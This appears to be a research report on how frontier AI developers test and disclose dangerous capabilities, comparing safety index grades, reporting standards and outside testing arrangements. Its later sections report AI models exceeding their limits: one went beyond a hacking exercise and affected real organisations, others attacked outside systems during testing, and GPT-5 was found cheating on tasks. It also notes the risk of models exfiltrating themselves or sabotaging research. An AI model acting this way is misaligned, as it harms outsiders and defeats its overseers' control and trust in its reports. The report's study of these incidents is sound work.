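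The adopters also differ in how they elicit a model's abilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all described giving models tools, allowing several attempts, and using versions with their refusals removed or reduced, but the number of attempts varied. OpenAI counted a hacking puzzle as solved if any of 12 tries succeeded, while Meta reported results for anything from one try to 30. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving a puzzle on each independent try has a 96 percent chance of solving it at least once in 30 tries (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). Two companies could therefore report very different scores for equally capable models.

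Google's description has a different weakness. The Institute's summary mentions tools and longer thinking time but no helpful-only model in Google's own tests, although Google gave outside testers a version with the filters off. This omission matters most for biology, where Google's verdict was the most reassuring. Google placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its alert threshold, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI treated their models as needing stronger safeguards and Meta rated Muse Spark "high risk" before safeguards. Google may well be right by its own standard, since the companies set different thresholds. But refusals can hide a model's ability, as they did in Halden's first test, and readers of Google's documents would want to know whether refusals affected Google's results too.

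Longer thinking time doesn't always improve elicitation, either. Google ran hacking tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think mode, and found that the model did significantly worse with it. For the other dangers, the Institute lists only Deep Think results.

### Trials with people

None of the nine companies reported a human uplift trial for the model under review. Such a trial is a controlled experiment, like Halden's, that measures how much a model's help improves people's performance. Google's manipulation study was also a controlled experiment, but it measured how much the model influenced participants, not how much it helped them do harm.

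Uplift trials are useful because a model can do well on written questions and still be little help to someone in a laboratory. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called the absence of trials "a big threat vector". Google makes a similar case for trials, calling the link between test results and real-world risk an open question.

Several adopters had run or taken part in trials of earlier models. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited Anthropic with the only biological-risk trials involving people among the seven companies it then covered. It listed a test of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people with the steps needed to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic ran two more trials for Claude Opus 4.6. One tested whether the model could act as an expert, creative biologist, and in the other, people with PhD-level expertise tried to work out the steps for reconstructing a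 difficult virus. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic relied on expert testers and automated tasks instead. No OpenAI system card since GPT-5's has mentioned a randomised trial. Meta ran two trials for Llama 3.1 in 2024 but reported none for Muse Spark.

Companies have decent reasons not to repeat a trial for every release. Recruiting and supervising volunteers takes time, and Anthropic followed Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.7 in under four months. A trial also adds less once a company has decided to treat a model as if it had crossed a risk threshold. Anthropic already applied its stronger biological safeguards to Opus 4.7 because it couldn't be confident that the model was below its first threshold, so a trial of how much the model helps novices would probably not have changed that decision.

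The argument is weaker when a company claims that a model falls below a threshold. If a trial finds that an older model gives significant help, a more capable successor probably does too, and the company needn't repeat the trial to justify its safeguards. But if the older model gives no significant help, the new one still might. Google is in this position with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The safety framework report it relies on draws on early results from a laboratory trial in which Panoplia Laboratories tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is older and weaker.

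The Panoplia trial compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet. The Frontier Model Forum coordinated the trial and shared its cost, which suggests that companies could practically pool the cost of regular trials. Each company would then have recent evidence about models close to its own, even if none could test every release.

### Comparing the grades

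The table shows the Risk Assessment grades from three editions of the index and the latest overall scores. xAI had published only a draft framework when the July 2025 edition came out.

| Company | Framework by June 2026 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Overall score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | B | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C- | C+ | C+ | 2.01 |
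| Meta | Yes | D | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | D- | 0.65 |
| Z.ai | No | F | D+ | F | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | Not graded | D | F | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | No | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

In July 2026, all four non-adopters got an F for risk assessment and all five adopters got higher grades. If the nine grades were assigned at random, there would be 126 equally likely ways to choose which four companies got the Fs. Only one of those ways gives the Fs to exactly the four non-adopters, so this split would happen by chance about 0.8 percent of the time.

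The calculation rules out chance about as well as a sample of nine companies allows, but it doesn't test whether publishing a framework caused the difference. The four non-adopters have other things in common that could explain it, such as releasing many of their models with open weights and being based outside the United States.

The overall scores separate the groups a little less cleanly. Among the 20 possible pairs of one of the five adopters and one of the four non-adopters, the adopter scores higher in 18. Both exceptions involve xAI, whose 0.65 is below Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba's 0.87. If the scores were assigned to the nine companies at random, the adopters would do at least this well about 3 percent of the time (4 in 126).

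xAI's two losses have little to do with its testing, since it beat both companies on risk assessment. They come mostly from the domain for current harms, in which xAI got an F while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-. The reviewers cited the use of Grok to make sexual images of people, including minors. This is a serious failing, but it's a different one from releasing a model without publishing its test results.

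Another problem with the overall score is that it favors adopters, because one of its six domains grades companies' safety frameworks and a company without one will do badly there. A rough correction is to multiply each overall score by six, subtract the framework grade, and divide the result by five. xAI then scores about 0.58, still below Z.ai and Alibaba at roughly 0.9 but just above DeepSeek at 0.56. Adopters still score higher than non-adopters in 18 of the 20 pairings, although rounding in the letter grades could reverse the order of xAI and DeepSeek.

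Even this doesn't remove the whole advantage. The information-sharing domain has an indicator for the Seoul commitments, which included a promise to publish a framework. Risk Assessment has no such indicator, so its grades are the better basis for comparison.

### How far the grades can be trusted

The split was much less clear seven months earlier, in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave Z.ai a D+ for risk assessment, higher than the D that Meta and xAI received. DeepSeek and Alibaba also got a D. Of the 15 pairings between an adopter and a non-adopter, the adopter had the higher grade in nine, the same grade in four and the lower grade in two.

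Yet the non-adopters' published tests were no better at the time. The Future of Life Institute's evidence for that edition lists no dangerous-capability results for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Z.ai may have earned some credit for telling the Institute that outside evaluators could publish their findings without censorship, but that wouldn't explain why DeepSeek got the same grade as xAI, which had by then published results for Grok 4 in biology, chemistry, hacking and deception.

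DeepSeek's grades show most clearly how much the grading can vary. The Institute found no published tests for R1 in both July and December 2025, yet DeepSeek's grade rose from an F to a D. It fell back to an F in 2026, when the Institute found no published tests for V4. The panel had six members in the first of these editions, eight in the second and seven in the third. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so a grade may be the average of only a few opinions.

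The reviewers seem to have been stricter in general in July 2026. Of the eight companies that appeared in both that edition and the previous one, six got a lower grade for risk assessment, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Meta's grade rose. Reviewers could reasonably expect more testing as models become more capable, so the lower grades may reflect a higher standard rather than worse work by the six companies.

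Small changes can also look larger than they are. OpenAI's overall grade dropped from a C+ to a C in July 2026 because its score had slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. (The text of the report still calls it a C+ at one point.)

A company's grade can also change little after a large improvement in its reporting. The Future of Life Institute counted one page on the most serious risks in Meta's Llama 4 card, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 4, 16 for OpenAI's o3 and eight for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's report on Muse Spark had more than 50 such pages and covered AI research and misalignment, which the Llama 4 card had not. This raised Meta's grade from a D to a D+. Meta's row in the coverage table is now almost the same as OpenAI's, but OpenAI got a C+. The reviewers may have had good reasons for the gap, since they also considered outside scrutiny, but the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

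Part of the explanation may be that the scale grades both how well a company assesses its model and how dangerous the model is. An F means no credible assessment and "serious harm uncontrolled", while an A requires a model with no potential for serious harm. A company could therefore test a dangerous model thoroughly, publish everything it found, and still lose marks because the model is dangerous. A grade for reporting alone would probably separate Meta further from the non-adopters.

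### Which companies changed what they publish

The tables of tests in the three editions are a more consistent guide. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. Meta said it had run some but gave almost no details, and xAI had reported none for Grok 3. By December, xAI had published results for Grok 4. By July 2026, Meta had caught up with the leaders in most areas.

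The leaders filled some gaps in their own records. According to the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic and OpenAI had described how they elicited a model's abilities as of July 2025, and Google had not mentioned it. By 2026, Google's documents covered its tools and methods at some length. OpenAI had relied on an outside group, Apollo Research, to test o3 for scheming, but for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 it also published its own tests of deception. Anthropic had not tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risks, but it later had two chemistry experts examine Opus 4.7.

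The non-adopters changed little over the same year. DeepSeek and Z.ai appeared in all three editions and published no detailed dangerous-capability assessment for any of the models graded.

This pattern fits the idea that a framework helps reporting, since xAI and Meta, whose reporting improved most over the year, had both recently published one. Meta's thin card for Llama 4 is a counterexample.

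### The limits of grading published documents

The reviewers grade what companies disclose, so a low score on the index could reflect either poor testing or secrecy, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledges. The Institute also assumes that official reports are truthful because it can't verify them. A company that published a long but careless assessment might therefore score rather well.

The choice of models also matters. The Institute graded xAI on Grok 4.1, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 on 7 April 2026, eight weeks before the cut-off for evidence. That card included xAI's most informative test of misalignment, an audit for harmful behaviour, so the reviewers probably saw a weaker record than they should have. The cut-off doesn't explain the choice, since the Institute graded DeepSeek on V4, which came out after the Institute chose its list of companies in April.

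Other companies also soon released newer models than those in the comparison. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the July releases of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1. The coverage table therefore records what each company tested for in the first half of 2026, not what it tests for now.

The five adopters aren't the only companies with frameworks either. The Institute chose companies mainly by the strength of their models and their continued investment, and it made sure to include companies from North America, Europe and Asia. The index doesn't cover Amazon and Microsoft, which have frameworks, or Moonshot, which doesn't.

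A more basic objection is that the publisher has a stake in the debate. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers are prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Some indicators reflect these views. For instance, a company's rating for information sharing depends partly on whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. A company could disagree with that statement and still be completely open about its tests. Companies also get credit in this domain for answering the Institute's own survey.

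Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, because the businesses that use these models decide how to adapt them and which safety controls to add. This is a fair point about safeguards. A bank that runs Mistral's model on its own computers may want different filters from a school, and Mistral can't install them for both. But it's a poor reason not to publish test results, because a business that has to choose its own controls needs to know what the model can do and is less able than the developer to run a full set of biological or cyber tests.

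The Institute's views probably affect the grades more than they affect the coverage table. Someone who thinks the risks of AI are exaggerated might give Anthropic a higher grade than a C+, or see no reason to fail DeepSeek. But they could still check the same documents and find tests for biological weapons in Anthropic's and none in DeepSeek's.

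## How well system cards report and interpret their tests

To judge what a biological weapons test in a system card proves, a reader needs details such as what the questions were like, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, and what score would have worried them. Even the developers with the fullest cards often leave these details out. The most serious gap tends to be in the last step, where a company concludes from the scores that its model is below a threshold.

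### What a reader needs to know about a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests. Its first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) related to chemical and biological weapons. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups.

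| Group | What the developer must report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The ability tested and the threat it relates to; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. With human graders: who they were, how they graded, how far they agreed. With an AI grader: which model, its instructions, whether anyone checked its grades |
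| Elicitation (3) | The model version tested; the safeguards active and any attempts to get around them; the methods used to draw out the model's full ability |
| Model performance (3) | Typical or highest scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline (5) | With a human comparison: who took part, how they scored, and what time, tools and incentives they had. Without one: why not, and what to compare the score with instead |
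| Interpretation (5) | The overall conclusion and its evidence; what results would have changed it; how performance may improve soon; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

At most 23 criteria can apply to one test, because some are alternatives. A developer gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only a stated minimum, and no points otherwise.

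Halden, the imaginary developer, could publish its 58 percent score, the virologists' 45 percent, the trial and the committee's reasons, and still lose marks. On threat relevance, it would need to say who it was worried about (novices with an undergraduate science degree) and why troubleshooting matters to them. It would also have to give its 30 percent cut-off and say that it was set before the test. A sample question, with anything sensitive blacked out, would show readers how hard the test was.

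The grading criteria would require Halden to explain that it at first counted refusals as wrong answers. If it had used an AI model to grade written answers, it would have to name that model, since AI graders can favour answers from models of their own family. Listing its elicitation methods (a literature search, ten attempts per question) would earn Halden half a point. Full marks would require sample prompts and the limits on the model's time and output.

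Halden would also have to report the margin of error, which for 58 percent on 200 questions is about 7 points either way. Including the 42 percent score from before the extra elicitation would show how much the elicitation added. The virologists' 45 percent means little unless readers know how many virologists there were and whether they could look things up. A tired, unpaid panel would set too low a baseline and make the model seem more dangerous than it is.

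The interpretation criteria are the most demanding. Halden's committee would have to describe a result that would have changed its mind, such as a trial in which the model's help made no difference. It would have to say how many days it had to consider the evidence and whether any member disagreed. It would also have to predict how much better the model might do as people find better ways to use it over the next three to six months, or over one to two years if the model has open weights.

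STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not safety. A company could get full marks for a useless test by describing it perfectly, though readers could then see that it was useless. Companies can also withhold dangerous details without losing marks if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish its statement.

Only information in the document under review counts, because readers shouldn't have to assemble the evidence themselves. This rule particularly affects Google, which described much of its elicitation for Gemini 3.1 Pro in an earlier model's report and would get no credit for that description.

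### How three reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard they had helped write to three reports from spring 2025. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because the documentation was among the most detailed available. For Gemini, they used the 27 June version so that the report's delay didn't count against it. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, then settled their differences with the third. The companies had a chance to object.

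| Report | Test | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (its best result) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-knowledge tests (its best results) | 5 of 19 |

None of the companies could have followed STREAM, which came out that August, so the scores are better read as a description of normal practice than as a list of failures. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in part or in full by at least one of the three reports, so each company could have improved a lot by copying the others. For example, all three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

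OpenAI's use of the virology test shows why such details matter. In its report, o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling and hidden the improvement. In OpenAI's defense, SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report, and OpenAI disclosed the format it used. OpenAI also clearly explained how it made ProtocolQA harder by removing the multiple-choice answers.

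All three reports missed the same seven criteria. None of the companies printed a sample question, fully described how it elicited the model's capabilities, or said what combination of results would have led to a different conclusion. The lack of sample questions is a particular problem for private tests. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, so readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

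Companies have reasons to be careful about publishing test questions, which could help an attacker or end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. But publishing one question out of 33 would do little harm to the test, and OpenAI showed in 2024 that a company can publish a question with the sensitive parts removed. Detailed elicitation methods are harder to publish, since they may be commercially valuable or show attackers how to get more out of a model. An independent body could review those details and vouch for them.

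Reed and colleagues scored only benchmarks, so Anthropic got no credit for its trial of Opus 4 with people. The three reports are also about 18 months old, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time.

### What score would have put Gemini 2.5 Pro over the line?

Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached its critical level for help with weapons because the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, looked for the evidence behind this conclusion. He found that Google mentioned open-ended testing by people trying to draw out dangerous help, but shared only the scores from six multiple-choice tests.

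Google compared those scores only with scores from older Gemini models, which were somewhat lower. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other published research. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took the harder version of the test. Even so, Google is unlikely to have meant that the model was safe because it knew less than an expert.

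Google doesn't say in the card what score would have put the model over the threshold, and it's quite possible that no score would have. The company may believe that multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model would help someone in a laboratory. That is a reasonable view, but it means the tests could have been reassuring only if the model had done badly, and it did well. Google's conclusion must then have rested mainly on evidence it didn't publish.

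Google may still have been right, since Halden didn't treat beating the experts on a written test as conclusive either. But Halden had decided in advance what its scores would mean, and readers would have learned a great deal from a sentence or two explaining how Google had planned to interpret its own. In sample text from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer states that a score below 60 percent is strong evidence against a dangerous ability, while a higher score is weak evidence for it and calls for more testing.

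Stein-Perlman found similar gaps at the other two companies. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Yet o3 matched or beat the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was reaching its ceiling. OpenAI didn't explain what separated "on the cusp" from over the threshold.

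In cybersecurity, OpenAI argued that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles. Deep research had solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI didn't say how many would be sufficient. Anthropic did better by giving thresholds for many of its individual tests, but it mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones decided the outcome. It often pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but it thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, so a weaker model could be dangerous too.

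A score threshold is also useful only if the testing brings out what a model can do. Google first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, although METR had earlier got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman admits that he picked these examples because they looked bad, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that the choice of method can affect scores more than the difference between one model and the next.

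He has collected his criticisms on a website, AISafetyClaims.org. The launch post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, makes the same complaint about Google's cyber tests. It calls the tests good but says Google didn't state which score would imply safety. The site examines whether companies' claims follow from their results, which STREAM doesn't try to judge. But the site depends much more than STREAM does on one critic's opinion.

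The companies' position soon changed. In a later post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. They argued instead that their safeguards would prevent misuse. This removes the awkward step from a high score to a reassuring verdict, at least for those models. (Google's later verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception, so for that model the old question remains.)

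*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what an attacker could gain by defeating them, and tests with safeguards show whether the safeguards work. Halden's first test shows how misleading tests with safeguards can be on their own.

### Audits that measure other things

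Several better-known audits cover far more companies, but only part of what they measure concerns dangerous capabilities. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) includes the survey closest to STREAM. It scored 20 evaluation reports, published by developers and outside testers between 2023 and early 2025, from 0 to 2 on nine criteria. The average score was 0.86.

Most reports explained what the testers had studied and at least outlined how. Few said much about what access the testers had to the model (an average score of 0.35) or how the company had chosen and paid them (0.15). Reports from outside testers were only slightly fuller than those from developers, averaging 0.98 compared with 0.80. Scores for Google DeepMind's four documents varied by much more than that, from 0.56 to 1.44.

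In the survey, the ten documents from companies that had published a framework by December 2025 averaged 0.95, while the three from Mistral and DeepSeek averaged 0.33. But some of the better documents came before their companies had frameworks. Cohere's February 2024 document scored 1.33 and Meta's Llama 3 paper scored 1.11, and the companies' later frameworks can't explain those scores.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The indicators cover a company's whole business, including where it got its training data, how much energy it used and who its customers are. The average score was about 41. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

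Only five of the indicators concern how companies assess and report risk. They cover whether a company names the risks it considered, publishes risk test results at release, lets others reproduce them, and identifies its outside testers. Companies met 32 percent of these on average. Four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) had tested for risks before release and published the results on time. Only IBM released enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its tests. Three companies (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

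The six companies on METR's list of those with frameworks averaged 33 percent on these five indicators, almost the same as the 31 percent averaged by the other seven. Much of this similarity is due to IBM, which met all five. Without it, the second group's average falls to 20 percent. The indicators also count any kind of risk, so a company could do well without testing whether its models help with weapons. IBM and AI21 Labs sell mainly to businesses, which may want detailed documentation for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The results still show that companies can report openly on risk without having a framework.

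The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, probably in part because the index changed. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, left only nine unchanged, and made several of the remaining ones stricter. Fewer companies also supplied their own reports, which tends to lower a score. But some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose, so the new method doesn't explain the whole decline.

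*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated xAI much higher than the Stanford-led index did. It used three language models to search public documents for 50 AI models and judge how completely each model's documents covered a list of topics. xAI scored about 80 percent, near the top with Microsoft and Anthropic. The Stanford-led index had scored xAI on Grok 3, which had no system card, while the Atlas came out after xAI had begun publishing cards. The Atlas also gives more weight to safety topics and less to training data, about which xAI discloses little.

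Even so, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation account for only 14 of the Atlas's 100 points. A company can earn these by describing its tests in specific terms, whether or not its conclusions follow from them. The method's great advantage is its low cost, under $3 for all 50 models. It could help people notice topics missing from a card, but it doesn't replace an expert who can tell whether a test was any good.

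Mamirov and colleagues also found that the documents for five leading models and 100 cards on Hugging Face used 947 different section headings, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A reader comparing two developers may struggle even to find the matching sections.

The Free Systems collection of trading cards, which covers 28 models from nine developers, is meant to help visitors compare the evidence on safety and look for gaps. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 28 models, and none are from Alibaba or Z.ai, so the collection is a guide to individual cards, not a representative sample of the industry.

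### Why length is a poor measure

Free Systems puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, which would take most people about two hours to read. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages long, which is too short for a proper account of tests for several kinds of catastrophe.

Page counts are much less informative among longer documents. By the Future of Life Institute's count, the Claude Opus 4 card had more than twice as many pages on the most serious risks as the o3 card. Yet OpenAI met 55 percent of the applicable STREAM criteria for ProtocolQA, while Anthropic's best result was 48 percent. Anthropic's extra pages covered risks and methods outside STREAM's scope, but they didn't make its biology benchmarks easier to check.

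A long card can also omit important results. Stein-Perlman notes that Anthropic called simulated attacks on networks a key indicator of catastrophic cyber risk. For one set of three, Anthropic left out Opus 4's actual results, which would have fit on one line, and reported only that the model did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two.

### The incentive to say less

Competition could make system cards worse. A company that finds its model dangerous has an incentive to play the danger down, because admitting it could bring new regulation or a delay that helps its rivals. That incentive grows as models become more capable, because governments are more likely to act on an alarming result. Companies also have more secrets to protect when AI speeds up their research, so they may rely more on private evidence that readers can't check.

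Haste would add to the problem. Companies in a hurry may test an early version of a model instead of the one they release, and outsiders would have less time to find mistakes before the next model arrives. Companies may also hand more of the writing to AI, which could be most harmful when AI is good enough that staff stop checking its work but still makes serious errors.

System cards could still become more thorough, because AI can run more tests and read far more of the records than people can. Governments, customers and rivals will also read the cards more closely as the risks grow, which could push developers to improve them. Changes so far have been mixed. Meta's report on Muse Spark was far better than its card for Llama 4, while SpaceXAI removed the numerical limits that had let readers check its claims.

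Public criticism is one of the few pressures on companies to write better cards, but it falls mostly on those that already publish the most. Reed and colleagues chose three of the most detailed reports because some other developers had published too little to score. Stein-Perlman concentrated on the same three companies and dealt with Meta's unpublished Llama 4 results in a footnote. xAI was caught contradicting itself when Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the company's limit on dishonest answers, but critics can't find such contradictions if a company publishes nothing.

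Wan and colleagues point out that reporting risks may also make a company easier to sue. All five Frontier Model Forum members that they scored ended up in the middle of their index. They suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but see little to gain from a very good one.

If a poor card attracts more hostility than a missing one, the safest choice for a company is to publish less. Critics can weaken this incentive and still criticize bad cards by asking the same question of companies that have published nothing. Someone who faults Google for leaving out the human scores on its biology tests could also ask DeepSeek and Alibaba for their models' scores.

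## Outside testers, time for testing and decisions to hold a model back

Many of the gaps in system cards would matter less if outsiders had tested the models and were free to report what they found. By mid-2026, four of the five adopters in the AI Safety Index had named outside testers for the models under review, and none of the four non-adopters had. But where companies disclosed the testing time, no tester had more than about three weeks. The companies also controlled much of what testers could publish. In the best-known cases where a company held a model back, its own tests seem to have prompted the decision.

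### Who tested which models

The table summarises what the Future of Life Institute found in system cards and in the companies' answers to its survey, up to 3 June 2026. AISI and CAISI are the British and American government institutes.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | AISI | Unreleased versions, with the model's reasoning visible | Not given | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review |
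| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | AISI, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and others | Helpful-only model | Two to three weeks | OpenAI must approve findings from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Model with safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and four others | Helpful-only model | Not given | Not given |
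| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named in the card | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, by its own account | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral | No public mention | n/a | n/a | n/a |

A few organisations do much of the outside testing. Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them, tested for OpenAI, Google and Meta. If its methods miss a problem, three leading developers may miss it too. The field is also short of people. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR chose not to test the model directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

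The depth of testers' access matters as much as the number of testers. OpenAI and Meta let outsiders use a helpful-only model, which has no trained refusals. Google switched off the filters relevant to each tester's subject but didn't mention a helpful-only model in its survey answer, so refusals could have lowered the scores, as they did in Halden's first test. OpenAI also gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of its monitoring, which made it easier for AISI to look for weaknesses.

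Most of these arrangements involve some dependence on the developer. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though AISI, CAISI and METR have no financial ties to it. OpenAI and Google both say that payment never depends on the results, but a small organisation that wants early access to the next model still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The testers Meta lists are the hardest to accept as independent. They include Scale AI, which Meta's AI chief founded, and several firms that helped Meta design its biology tests.

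Testers have the least freedom to publish what they learn before a model's release. Outsiders who test an OpenAI model after release may publish without asking, but a confidentiality agreement covers their pre-release work. OpenAI and Google also have the final say over what their own system cards report about outside tests. Some of the secrecy is the testers' choice, since AISI and CAISI sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

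AISI has published findings that reflected badly on a model and on AISI itself. On 4 August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model, had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in which it was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then but no longer is. The test also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models, and such deep access can make outside tests dangerous as well as informative.

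Models from developers without a framework still get some outside testing. Besides the government tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3, METR (2025) ran capability tests on the earlier Kimi K2 Thinking.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

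The survey suggests that outside testers had somewhat more time a year later. When asked for the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release, OpenAI and Google both chose "more than two weeks" rather than "more than three weeks". This is better than days but still far short of months, and because it's a maximum, other testers may have had less.

METR's work on Anthropic's models shows what testers can do in that time. Before the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be more confident.

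More time with the model would have solved only part of this problem, because METR had run short of hard tasks. New ones take time to write, but evaluators could write them between releases if they had the staff.

Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access for its assessment of Mythos 5.1, which METR completed by 1 September. METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic didn't pay for the work, but it could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. Readers who saw in the system card that METR had assessed the model might easily think the assessment was more independent than it was.

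Information from a developer can still make a short test more useful. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered during METR's assessment of GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, and the review found many cases of the model cheating on tasks.

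This partly supports OpenAI's defence of shorter testing, since an AI reviewer can read far more in a day than a person. But automation does little to speed up tests that depend on people, such as Halden's laboratory trial, which outsiders could hardly organise in two or three weeks.

### Models at work before outsiders have finished

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether outside testing was complete before "broad internal deployment", when many teams have the model for normal use. Meta said it was, while OpenAI said outside testers finished afterwards. The Institute records no answer for Anthropic or Google.

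OpenAI's order makes sense if the main danger is a customer who wants to build a weapon. Employees are easier to monitor than the public, and their everyday use of a model may reveal problems that tests miss. But the order does not protect against a model that causes harm from inside the company. OpenAI accepted in its survey answer that a highly capable hacking model could "plausibly succeed" at copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research, if it were inclined to try. The company said an AI system was checking the full history of its standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and alerting staff to suspicious actions.

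In July 2026, a month after the Institute stopped collecting evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during internal benchmark testing (MacRumors, 2026). Anthropic and Meta found that their own models had attacked outside systems in similar circumstances. Earlier outside testing might not have prevented these incidents, since they happened during tests rather than everyday work, but they show that a model can harm outsiders before its release.

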